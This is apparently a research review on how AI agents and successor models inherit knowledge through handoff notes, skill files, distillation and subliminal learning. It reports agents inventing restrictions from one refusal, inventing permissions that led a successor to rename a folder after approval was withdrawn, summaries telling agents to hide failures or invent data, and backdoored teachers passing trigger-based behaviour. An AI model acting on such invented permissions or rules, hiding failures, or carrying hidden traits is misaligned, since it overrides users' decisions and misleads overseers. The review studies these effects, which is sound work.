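A handoff note can fail because its writer did not know something, because the writer knew it and left it out, or because the reader could not use what the note contained. In real work these failures are hard to tell apart, since nobody can check what the writer knew. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, avoided this problem by building 56 small text games with hidden rules. Each game's rules can be stated as five to eight facts, so a grader can check any note against a complete list.

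### One agent with eight lives, or eight agents with one

In one game, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show the settings the dials need by being off, dim, bright or blinking. One button starts a timed operation. The other completes it, but only if the dials match and the player has made one further move. If three moves pass without a correct completion, everything stops. Four completions win the game. The player is given no explanation of these rules and has to work out which moves made the lamps change or the game end.

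Someone who knows a game's rules can state them briefly. For example, "Two lamps show the settings for the two dials. Match them. Press the first button, make one other move, then press the second, all within three moves. Four rounds win" takes fewer than 200 characters. Liu wrote a note of at most 300 characters for every game and tested the notes on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the weakest model in the study. The model reached the goal in 95.8% of lives (single attempts) with the notes and in 0.6% without them. Memorizing a route doesn't help, because the layout and starting values change from one life to the next.

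Liu then compared two ways of learning the rules. In one, a single agent played eight lives and kept its whole history. In the other, eight copies of the same model played one life each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. Each copy saw only the note it inherited and its own life. Each life had a score from 0 to 5, and Liu averaged the scores for the last four lives.

All six models learned less in the chain. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.96 with no information, 3.77 in the chain, 4.41 as a single agent and 4.96 with Liu's own notes. The share of its learning that the chain lost was therefore

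(single agent − chain) / (single agent − no information) = (4.41 − 3.77) / (4.41 − 1.96) ≈ 26%

This share ranged from 19% for GPT-6 Astra to 48% for GPT-5.6 Luna. For four of the six models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent did on its fourth life.

The chain differs from the single agent in several ways, so Liu ran two more versions to separate their effects. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's results on the ten games where its chain lost the most.

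| What each new life starts with | What the writer of the note can read | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The full record of every life so far | 3.47 |
| The full record of every earlier life | No note | 4.29 |
| The same agent's own history | No note | 4.24 |

The differences between neighbouring rows add up to the whole loss:

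4.24 − 1.65 = (4.24 − 4.29) + (4.29 − 3.47) + (3.47 − 1.65)

2.59 = −0.05 (changing the agent) + 0.82 (compressing once) + 1.82 (compressing repeatedly)

A fresh agent given the full record did as well as the agent whose experience it recorded. Fitting the record into 300 characters lowered scores, but writing each note from the previous note lowered them more than twice as much. When writers could read the full record, GPT-6 Astra recovered 82% of the loss, GPT-6.1 Sol 70%, and GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model, 40%. These figures probably overstate the benefit slightly, because Liu chose games where the original chain had done badly, and some of those chains may have done badly by chance. Across all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points it had lost, or about 61%.

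### Why the rules drop out

The notes show that a chain usually preserves conclusions but rarely adds missing ones. In GPT-6.1 Sol's chains, a fact that was right in one note was still right in the next 89% of the time. A missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time.

The game with the dials suggests why. A player who presses the first button and sees everything stop three moves later might write that the button is dangerous. The next player sees that guess but not the moves that led to it, so it cannot compare them with what happens in its own life. In one of Liu's examples, GPT-6.1 Sol's chain collected guesses about what had ended each life, while writers who could read the full record found the rule. Theories of iterated learning predict this kind of loss when each learner sees only what the previous one produced.

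The loss also depended on how long a game took to understand. GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing (0.03 points) on games that the single agent solved within two lives, 0.62 on those it solved in the third or fourth life, and 1.01 on those it solved later or never. Weaker models lost the most on games that the strongest models found easy. Better models therefore still have the problem, but on harder games.

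Different instructions to the writer barely helped. On the ten games in the table, the chain's score rose from 1.65 to 1.98 when Liu asked each agent to revise the note it had inherited. It fell to 1.57 when he asked for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. With 1,500-character notes, the score was 3.49 when writers were asked to mark what they had verified and record what they could not explain, compared with 3.83 for the plain request. Longer notes did help, probably because they have room for observations the writer has not yet understood. Where developers can keep the raw record, Liu recommends giving it to whoever writes the next summary.

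These results concern knowledge that the agents had not yet worked out. Every rule in these games can be written in a note, as Liu's own notes prove, so the experiment cannot show what happens to a skill that nobody can put into words. The successors were also copies of their predecessors. Changing the agent did no harm, which shows that a model can learn from a record of play by a copy of itself, but not that a different model could.

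### What writers leave out

Sometimes the writer has already seen everything the successor needs and only has to choose what to include. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) had six other models take over GPT-5's unfinished work. In 300 tasks, the new model had to locate the code relevant to a software issue. It received either the latest part of the record of GPT-5's work or structured notes of the same length, in which GPT-4.1 had listed facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. The structured notes contained 93.0% of the relevant file paths GPT-5 had come across, compared with 12.6% for the latest part of the record. All six models located the relevant lines more accurately with the structured notes.

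Another 739 tasks tested whether a model could carry on properly, for instance by respecting a choice the user had already made. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 met every requirement of a task.

| What GPT-5.4 received | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|
| The latest part of the record | 44.7% |
| A prose summary | 42.8% |
| Structured notes | 52.1% |
| The full record | 57.9% |
| The correct current state of the task | 85.3% |

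Structured notes helped here, although Liu's ledger had not. Headings can remind a writer to include a file path it has seen, but they can't supply a rule it hasn't inferred. The advantage is also less certain than it looks in the table. When Li, Maeda and colleagues added a check on whether models reported an order's status correctly, structured notes did worse than the latest part of the record for five of the six models. But four of those differences were within the margin of error.

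Notes may save effort without making success much more likely. In *Handoff Debt* (2026), Dipesh KC and Anjila Budathoki interrupted coding agents and gave their unfinished work to successors. Compared with successors given only the files, those with the raw record took 57–59% fewer steps at the median, and those with notes took 20–46% fewer. The number of problems solved improved less, and less consistently.

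### Permissions and restrictions that nobody gave

A model can also add false claims to the notes it writes. When an agent's history grows too long for the model to read at once, many systems have the model summarize it and continue from the summary alone. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, gave two small models office and coding tasks, along with a hidden ledger of which actions needed approval. Two AI readers looked for claims in the summaries that the ledger contradicted. They confirmed invented restrictions in 1.2% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 2.4% of gpt-oss-20b's, and invented permissions in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. The true rates may be higher, because the AI readers checked only the summaries that an automatic filter had flagged.

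False permissions are rare but can do harm. In one task, Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder and then withdrew his approval. The summary recorded the approval, with a condition attached, but not the withdrawal, and the successor renamed the folder in two of four runs. In 18 of the 42 false permissions that Chu traced in the main tests on new tasks, the writer's own record contained a withdrawal that the writer left out.

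To measure the effect on successors, Chu replaced the false sentences with neutral filler and ran the same successors again. Unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. Successors that received the full history took no unauthorized actions. However, Chu combined two sets of runs after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller fall, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs.

Removing invented restrictions had much less effect. In the main planned test, successors asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and in 119 with the false sentences replaced, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many of these restrictions arose when an agent asked to publish to the wrong place, was refused, and recorded the refusal as a general need for approval. Deleting that sentence still left the successor without the correct publishing target. When Chu wrote in the true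 permission, including that target, successors asked for confirmation in only 43 runs.

Most of the restrictions that the models invented during development followed reasoning, before the summary, that an ordinary action might need approval. The models' instructions included the sentence "Some actions need approval", which Chu replaced with one limiting approval to actions named in the rules or the user's request. On new tasks, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, while requests for approvals that the ledger required barely changed. Chu tested small models on artificial tasks, but larger developers have seen related problems. Chu cites an OpenAI report that flagged instructions to hide failures or make up missing data in 2.15% of the summaries one model wrote during training and 0.27% of another's.

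### What readers cannot use

In the takeover tasks, GPT-5.4 did much better with the correct current state than with the full record, which contained what had happened but left the model to work out what followed from it. In one task, the notes recorded that an agent had already updated an order's address, but Qwen 3.5 Plus updated it again and never submitted the remaining report. Such repeats occurred in only two of the 114 runs where the structured notes explicitly recorded the update.

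A note that describes a skill leaves more for the reader to work out. Developers now write "skill files", which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts and examples, that an agent opens when a task needs them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skill files that people had selected and reviewed, using 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and agent software. With the files, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points.

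A skill file that works for a strong model may mislead a weaker one. In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models unchanged skill files that had helped a strong model. In six of eight comparisons, the weaker model did worse than with no skill file. The researchers then had both models attempt the same tasks, listed the steps each took, and added to the file the steps that only the strong model had carried out properly.

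| Weaker model and task | No skill file | Original file | File with steps added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, spreadsheets | 15.5% | 25.5% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, spreadsheets | 48.0% | 39.5% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, questions on Treasury documents | 17.1% | 8.6% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, data analysis | 19.3% | 7.3% | 22.0% |

In one spreadsheet task, for example, GPT-4.1 mini stopped when the workbook recalculated without an error, and did not reopen it to check the changed cells. Strong models tend to make such checks without being told, so a file can omit them and still work well in a test on a strong model. These unwritten checks are close to Collins's relational tacit knowledge. Lan and colleagues found the missing steps by comparing behaviour, without asking the strong model to explain what it did. The strong model's own pass rate on spreadsheets also rose, from 67.5% to 76.5%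 with one adapted file and to 81.3% with another.

The repair needs tasks that the strong model can already solve, and it can't supply an ability that the weaker model lacks. On the Treasury documents, GPT-4.1 mini finished only 1.5 points above its score without a file.

### Skill files from older models to newer ones

A successor is usually more capable than its predecessor, so transfer from a weaker model to a stronger one matters more than the reverse. In *Branch2Skill* (2026), the newer GPT-5.5 developed skill files from GPT-5.4's attempts. Using these files raised GPT-5.5's score from 37.6% to 56.5% on a mathematics test and from 41.8% to 73.6% on spreadsheets. The result shows that a predecessor's experience can help its successor, but not that the predecessor could have explained what it had learned.

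Advice from a weaker model can also hold a stronger one back. *WikiSkill* (2026) describes skill files from Qwen-3.5-4B that recommended single-line Python commands, which helped that small model avoid errors. The same advice discouraged Gemini 3.5 Flash from writing a complete script, which would have worked better. The study concludes that stronger models do not always produce better skill files. *Program-Aided Patchable Skill Evolution* (2026) reports the opposite pattern among three models, where files from the strongest worked best for every model that used them. Both results can hold if the quality of a file depends on whether the model that uses it has the same difficulties as the model that wrote it.

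A file's usefulness also depends on what its author did before writing it. When Li, Liu and colleagues asked three agents to write their own skill files before attempting each task, the agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no files. Some files contained errors stated confidently, and the agents never opened others. *Learning by Doing* (2026) instead drew its files from tasks that a teacher model had solved and a checker had confirmed, and pass rates rose in all 26 comparisons. However, in each comparison on one set of office tasks, agents with the files passed 73 to 94 tasks that they had failed without them, but failed 14 to 32 that they had previously passed.

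Even notes from solved tasks may not generalize if each note covers too much. In *Break It Down, Pass It On*, Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026) had models write advice for their own later use. Advice drawn from whole tasks lowered average success by 1.2 points, while advice drawn from smaller subtasks raised it by 1.9. Notes about a whole task tend to include details that won't recur, while a subtask such as finding the right file is part of many different tasks.

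### Documents about conduct

Developers also write documents about how a model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These documents can fail in the same ways as a note about a game or a spreadsheet.

Blandfort and Pawar found that models are poor at describing their own general habits, so a predecessor may not know what to write. Liu's results suggest a related danger: people who revise such documents using only the last edition risk inheriting its conclusions without the cases behind them. Keeping those cases would let the next writer notice a pattern that no single case reveals.

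Other habits go unwritten because they have never caused trouble. Suppose a model always asks before deleting files, and its developers rely on this but have never written it down. Its successor may not ask. Developers could look for such gaps with the method Lan and colleagues used, giving both models the same document and tasks and comparing what they do.

A successor may also read a correct instruction, such as "Be candid", and still act differently from its predecessor because it was trained differently. More detailed criteria would help, but probably not completely, since even 144 criteria left out part of what made readers prefer one story to another. A model that helps draft the document could also introduce a mistake by turning one refused request into a general prohibition, as Chu's agents did.

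These applications are extrapolations. The relay games, the takeover benchmark and the skill-file studies all score tasks with checkable results. None of them has one generation of a model write guidance on conduct for the next, then compares the two on cases the guidance doesn't cover. The closest experiment trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on reflections about honesty, but it involved no successor.

Researchers could test this directly by giving each of several copies of a successor different guidance, such as the predecessor's description of itself, a document written from records of the predecessor's behaviour, or a revision of the previous edition. Another copy would get no guidance, because a newer model may already behave much like the predecessor. Researchers would then compare each copy with the predecessor on new dilemmas. If every copy still differed, they could not tell whether the documents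 were poor or no document would have been enough, because they would have no equivalent of Liu's own notes to show that an adequate document was possible.

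## Training a successor on its predecessor's outputs

Developers can train the successor to reproduce its predecessor's outputs instead of writing guidance for it. This is called distillation, with the predecessor as teacher and the successor as student. It is the main way to pass on a skill that nobody has put into words, because it doesn't require a description of the skill. Developers still need inputs that call for the skill, and the student can learn only from what the teacher's outputs on those inputs reveal.

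### What the student copies

Suppose a model tags films, and for one film it gives "dark comedy" a probability of 0.6, "violence" 0.3 and "romance" 0.1. Researchers call such probabilities soft labels. A student gives the same tags 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Both models would answer "dark comedy", so comparing their top answers shows no difference. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does show one. With *t* for the teacher's probability of each answer and *s* for the student's,

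KL(teacher || student) = sum over answers of t × ln(t / s)

0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.8) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.1) ≈ −0.173 + 0.330 + 0 = 0.157

The result is in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average divergence over many inputs, which is zero only when the student's and teacher's probabilities are identical. Most of the divergence here comes from "violence", to which the student assigns a third of the probability that the teacher does. A student trained only on the top answer gets no information that the teacher also gave "violence" a substantial probability.

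Soft labels aren't always available. A company that sells access to a model may reveal only the text the model produces, and two models may divide text into different tokens, which makes their probabilities hard to compare. In such cases the teacher generates answers and the student trains to predict them token by token, though each answer is only one of many the teacher could have given.

Training on the teacher's text has another weakness. The student practises continuing from the teacher's words, but once in use it has to continue from its own, including its mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the attempt. At each token, the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given to the next one, and training moves the student towards them. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, report that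 the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use this method. It usually swaps the two models in the formula:

KL(student || teacher) = sum over answers of s × ln(s / t)

For the film, this "reverse" divergence is about 0.120. The change looks minor, but it strongly affects whether the student learns new facts.

The teacher can be the same model as the student, with extra information in its prompt, such as a demonstration. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the model learns to act without that information. If the information were a handoff note, this training could in principle spare the successor from rereading it every session.

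### Moving a user's habits to a new phone model

*Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) applies distillation to the problem of replacing a personalized language model on a phone. The phone can adapt a model to its user's habits, such as how they tag films, by training a personal adapter on private data, but the adapter fits only one base model. Moving from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B, for example, reduces the number of layers from 28 to 24 and expands the vocabulary from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000, so the old adapter no longer loads. If the phone has deleted the user's past choices, it can't train a new adapter on them either.

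Heirloom uses the old model as a teacher before the phone discards it:

1. Run the old model, with its personal adapter, on stored inputs such as film descriptions, and record the probability it gives each possible tag.
2. Remove the old model from memory and load the new one.
3. Train a new adapter to minimize KL(old model || new model), starting from a general film-tagging adapter that the phone's maker supplies.

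The models' different vocabularies don't matter here because both choose from the same 15 tags. The recorded probabilities for 128 films take up about 3.8 kilobytes, compared with 35 megabytes for the personal adapter for Qwen3-1.7B.

The researchers tested this with the records of 19 people who had each tagged 92 to 251 films. The table shows the new model's accuracy minus the old personal model's, in percentage points, on films that neither had trained on for that user.

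| How the new model learned | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| General adapter only, no transfer | −15.4 | −12.1 | −13.7 |
| Stored inputs, old model without the personal adapter | −10.6 | −15.0 | −14.1 |
| Stored inputs, old personal model's top answers | −1.1 | −2.7 | −2.0 |
| Stored inputs, old personal model's probabilities | +1.9 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
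| Public film descriptions, old personal model's probabilities | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.9 |
| Film descriptions invented by the new model, old personal model's probabilities | −1.3 | −2.2 | −2.1 |
| Retraining on the user's own tags | +2.4 | +2.3 | +0.1 |

With stored inputs, distillation roughly preserved the old model's accuracy and came within 1.7 points of retraining on the user's own tags. Training on soft labels gave results 1.8 to 3.3 points better than training on top answers. Without the personal adapter, the teacher did much worse on the same inputs, so the benefit came from what the old model had learned about the user.

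Copying the adapter worked less well than distillation, even when the new model could load it. When a later version with the same architecture replaced Qwen3-4B, copying the adapter lowered the score by 7.2 points, and the new model mistagged 23% of the films the old one had tagged correctly. With distillation from stored inputs, the score fell by 0.8 points and the new model mistagged 13% of those films. Copying did worse because an adapter depends on the weights around it, which had changed in the later version.

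The stored-input result needs some caution as evidence that judgement can be passed on. The old adapter had trained on those same films with the user's tags, so the old model often just reproduced the tags that the phone had deleted. The results without stored inputs are better evidence, because the public descriptions covered only films outside the user's own records, and the old model's answers about those films still transferred most of the personalization. This suggests that the old model had learned something about the user's taste that applied to other films.

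Free text gives the new model less to learn from. In another test, the models wrote headlines in the style of ten users, and the new model trained on up to 512 headlines written by the old one. Headlines were scored by their overlap with the user's own. This distillation recovered 78% of the old personal adapter's advantage over a general one in the smaller Qwen upgrade and 117% in the larger. Retraining on the users' own headlines did better for nine of the ten users in each upgrade, although it could also draw on more articles. Adding information about the old model's token probabilities brought no clear improvement, so their absence may not explain the whole shortfall.

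Distillation also preserves the old model's mistakes. In two of the three film-tagging upgrades, the distilled successor got fewer previously correct answers wrong than the retrained one did (14% against 21%, and 13% against 17%), but the retrained one corrected more of the old model's errors. The better method depends on whether the user wants the successor to be right or to behave like its predecessor.

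### Behaviour on inputs nobody sampled

A new model learns more from its predecessor when its training inputs cover more of the situations it will face. For 100 Heirloom users with 450 product reviews each, distillation from 128 of each user's reviews left the new model 0.9 points below the old one at predicting that user's ratings. Distillation from all 450 put it 0.7 points above.

Coverage matters more for behaviour that appears only under rare conditions. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested teachers with a backdoor that made them refuse to answer when the prompt contained a particular trigger. The teachers refused almost every time the trigger appeared, but students trained on the teachers' text picked up little of this behaviour. Students trained on probabilities could pick up substantially more. The amount of exposure to the trigger during training also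 mattered.

A useful habit could fail to transfer just as a backdoor can, although losing the backdoor may be good. Distillation removes the need to describe a skill, but someone still has to choose inputs that bring it out. The unwritten habit of asking before deleting files, for example, may be lost if none of the training tasks involves deletion, and developers can add such tasks only if they know about the habit.

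Filtering can create gaps too. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), a teacher model, DeepSeek-V3.2, corrects a student's faulty reasoning. The method drops problems the teacher can't solve from the training data, so the student sees no examples of how to respond to a problem too hard for its teacher, such as by admitting uncertainty.

### Similar accuracy, different answers

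A student model can be as accurate as its teacher and still give different answers. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues showed this in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), using networks that sort pictures into 100 classes. The student had the same architecture as the teacher, so a perfect copy was possible, but the two agreed on fewer than 80% of test pictures even after the researchers added 50,000 artificial pictures to the training data. With little extra data, the student was more accurate than its teacher, and its accuracy fell as agreement rose.

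Agreement between a student and its teacher can also be misleading, because any two good classifiers will agree on easy pictures. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained other students to imitate an independent teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher almost as much as its own students did.

The students disagreed with the teacher even on pictures they had trained on, so a shortage of examples can't fully explain the gap. In a simpler experiment, a student reached 79% agreement on its training pictures after 300 passes through them and only 83% after 5,000. Training produced a near-exact copy only when the student started close to the teacher's final weights. When the researchers mixed some of those weights into the student's starting weights, a mixture with 25% of the teacher's weights still led to a different solution, while one with 37.5% led to nearly perfect agreement.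 Starting from the teacher's *initial* weights made no measurable difference to agreement on new pictures.

These were small image networks, but more recent work on language models has had similar results. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) found that training on a teacher's text made students harder to distinguish from it, but a classifier could still tell them apart better than chance. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between how closely students' responses matched the teacher's and how well the students performed.

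Developers can measure fidelity separately by checking how much probability the teacher assigns to the student's own text. In a mathematics run in *ResOPD* (2026), two distillation methods began at about 0.46 nats per token, where a lower value means the text is more like the teacher's. One fell to 0.36 and the other levelled off near 0.385. This measure needs no answer key, but it covers only the prompts that someone chose.

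Differences that a task score misses may matter a great deal in use. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, collects evidence that students can keep their score while losing a teacher's well-judged confidence, its judgment about when to decline requests, or its resistance to misleading inputs. One study of distilled code models found differences in up to 62% of behaviour that accuracy tests had missed. Wang proposes that developers publish a statement of what each student lost and why the loss is acceptable. This would help with known properties, but developers could not report the loss of a competence they never knew the teacher had.

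### Imitating the form of an answer

Some student models copy how a teacher works more readily than they copy its results. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) trained a model on Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs and measured how similarly the two used software tools. Their similarity rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while the student's similarity to an unrelated model fell slightly. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a coding agent trained on records of Claude's work. The student used every kind of action its teacher did, but working like Claude was not enough to succeed, since by one measure the student's successful attempts were hardly more similar to the teacher's than its failed ones were (0.204 against 0.193).

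Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated form, fact and skill more carefully. They made up 25 tables, each assigning a random digit to every pair of digits, so that a model could learn the entries only by memorizing them. The student had memorized 20 tables and could use them in a chain, feeding each result into the next step. It couldn't handle branches, which require computing two results separately and then combining them. One teacher had also memorized the other five tables, and another could also handle branches.

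Across four models, on-policy distillation with the reverse divergence taught branching well. Students solved 79.1% of problems with branching patterns that neither they nor their teacher had trained on, compared with 0.7% when the teacher had no ability the student lacked. But students learning the missing tables from the other teacher answered only 13.1% of single lookups correctly. In longer problems, one of these students formatted every step correctly and carried each result forward properly, but most of the numbers it looked up were wrong.

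The direction of the divergence explains most of this. The reverse form weights each possible answer by the student's probability, while the forward form uses the teacher's. Under the reverse form, an answer to which the student gives almost no probability therefore barely counts, even if the teacher gives it a probability near 1. Switching to the forward form raised accuracy on the missing tables from 11% to 54% in Qwen3-4B and from 33% to 94% in Gemma-2-2B.

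The pattern was similar but less clear on ordinary questions. A teacher trained on events in 2026 answered 84.6% of questions about them, but its student did not improve on those questions. A mathematics teacher raised its student's score from 35 to 48 out of 201 problems. However, the event teacher's student also improved on these problems, to 39, so some of the gain may not come from the mathematics teacher's skill.

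These results suggest that a developer can state a new fact in a sentence and use on-policy distillation for a skill that is harder to describe. But the branching skill in this experiment is easy to describe, since "work out each branch before combining them" covers most of it. Tang and Yang therefore showed that a skill can be passed on without a description, but not that this works for a skill that can't be described.

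### Teachers that are too strong or too different

A better teacher does not always produce a better student. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights. They measured each model's loss, which is lower when it predicts text better, and fitted a formula with this structure:

student's loss = teacher's loss + imitation gap

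The gap between the student's loss and the teacher's shrinks when the student is larger or trains on more text, and grows when the teacher improves while the student stays the same. If a better teacher's loss is 0.10 lower and the gap grows by 0.04, the student's loss still falls by 0.06. But if the gap grows by 0.12, the student's loss rises by 0.02, leaving it worse off than with the weaker teacher. Busbridge and colleagues call this second outcome the capacity gap, and find that it depends on how well each model can learn, which is only partly a matter of size.

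They also found that with enough text or computing power, ordinary training does at least as well as distillation. A developer with plenty of original data may therefore not need the predecessor to teach general language ability. The predecessor is more useful when its training data no longer exist, as with the deleted film tags.

Sometimes the student can't represent what the teacher relies on. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) analyses image classifiers trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to pictures. In its simplified model, the "bad" teacher performs well but uses a feature the student can't detect, so its outputs are unsuitable for training that student.

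The predecessor and successor may also approach problems differently. Li, Zuo and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B-Base two teachers with broadly similar scores in mathematics. At the start of training, one teacher's most likely next tokens overlapped more with the student's, and the student learned more from that teacher. The overlap with the other teacher caught up later in training, but the student's performance with that teacher did not. One remedy was to train the student on text written by the teacher before starting on-policy distillation.

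### A successor stronger than its teacher

Training a successor to match a weaker predecessor can undo its progress. Li, Zuo and colleagues took a small model that had improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and trained it to match its earlier version. Its performance returned almost exactly to the earlier level. Using a larger model from the same family as the teacher lowered the student's performance just as far, even though this teacher scored slightly higher than the improved student. The teacher's score was therefore a poor guide to what the student would learn.

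A successor that imitates its predecessor more closely also picks up its blind spots. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) analyses cases in which the teacher has missed some structure in the task. The student's answers keep getting closer to the teacher's after they have stopped getting closer to the truth. A stronger successor has more to lose from this, because it might have found the missing structure on its own.

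Still, a student model can outperform its teacher. Some students in Busbridge and colleagues' experiments predicted text better than their smaller teachers, and Heirloom's transfer to Qwen3.5-2B slightly improved film tagging. Heirloom also limits the possible damage because it trains only an adapter for one task and leaves the new base model's weights unchanged.

Another way to protect a stronger successor is to teach it only what its predecessor gained from a particular round of training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses two versions of the weaker teacher, from before and after reinforcement learning. Comparing their probabilities can separate what the training changed from the teacher's older habits and limitations. This requires developers to keep the earlier version as well as the finished one.

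## Traits that pass through unrelated training data

Training on a predecessor's outputs can pass on more than the skill those outputs show. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire a trait from examples that seem unrelated to that trait, an effect they named subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

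### An owl preference in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues instructed a copy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls, and then had it continue lists of numbers. Given 192, 437 and 362, for example, it might add 654, 823 and 571. The researchers discarded every answer that contained anything besides numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the same model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about owls. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards.

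Students trained on numbers from a copy without the instruction showed no comparable rise, so training on number lists alone did not cause it. Cloud and colleagues also had other models judge the numbers and, in a separate test, put the numbers in a model's prompt. Neither test revealed the trait (reported in Hadley and Gultepe, 2026, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*). A model can therefore pick up the trait by training on the lists even when reading them in its prompt has no effect.

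The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, but was mostly absent when teacher and student started from different initial weights. Harmful tendencies can pass this way too. Morgulis and Hewitt note in *Subliminal Steering* (2026) that students of badly behaved teachers have become somewhat worse behaved in general, without picking up any specific disposition.

### Digit recognition from three spare outputs

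GPT-4.1 nano already had information about owls, so its training only had to make one available answer more likely. Cloud and colleagues also tested a small image network that started with no knowledge. It had one output for each of the ten handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained a teacher to recognize digits using the first ten outputs. They then trained a student with the same initial weights to match only the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. The student saw no digits or labels during training, yet it recognized more than half of the digits in a standard test, compared with about 10% for guessing.

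Kitkana and Arora repeated this experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). The students averaged 55.3%, with individual results between 26% and 76%. A skill had passed through outputs unrelated to it, though how much passed varied widely.

### Why imitation pulls a matching student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about the simplest case, in which a teacher and a student have the same initial weights and the teacher takes one small training step on some task. If the student then takes a sufficiently small step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, its step cannot point against the teacher's. To a first approximation, the student's step therefore cannot make it worse at the teacher's task, and will usually make it better.

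The reasoning is short if the student minimizes the squared difference between the outputs:

1. Call the teacher's change in weights Δ(T). For a small change, the teacher's output on a given input shifts by about J Δ(T), where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight.
2. The student still gives the output that the teacher gave before its step, so this shift is exactly the gap that the student has to close.
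3. Training changes each of the student's weights according to how much it would help to close the gap. With *r* for the step size and Jᵀ for the same table with rows and columns exchanged, the student's change is Δ(S) = r Jᵀ J Δ(T).
4. The overlap between the two changes is Δ(T) · Δ(S) = r × |J Δ(T)|². A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher.
5. The teacher moved in the direction that most quickly reduced its error on the task. A step that overlaps with that direction reduces the student's error on the task as well.

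For example, in a model with two weights, the teacher's training might raise them by 0.3 and 0.1. A spare output rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and by 2 for each unit of the second, so the teacher's spare output rises by 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the student changes its weights by 0.1 × 0.5 × (1, 2) = (0.05, 0.10). The overlap between the teacher's change and the student's is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.025. The student has raised both weights, as the teacher did, although it was only correcting a spare output.

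A student with different initial weights has a different table J. It can close the same gap through changes that don't make it better at the teacher's task, so the guarantee no longer holds. But the theorem shows only that shared initial weights are enough for the effect, not that they are necessary.

The theorem also covers only one small step, while real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora therefore measured the overlap throughout the digit experiment. It was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. When they removed the overlapping part from every update, the student matched the spare outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%. A slight push in a consistent direction had evidently produced the whole skill. Weakening the push early in training, rather than removing it, left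 accuracy at 49.0%.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extended the mathematics to explain two further features of this experiment. Adding spare outputs transfers more of the skill, because each one reflects a different combination of the features the network also uses for digits. Random noise works better than real pictures because it activates a wider range of those features.

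The change that passes between language models may be quite simple. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that an instruction to love an animal acts much like a steering vector added to the model's activations. Training a student on numbers written by a teacher with this instruction gave the student a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all the transfer. Blank and colleagues could also predict which preferences would pass. For four of the 16 animals, the vector could not make the original model choose that animal, and students did not acquire those four preferences.

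### The dispute over adapters and shared structure

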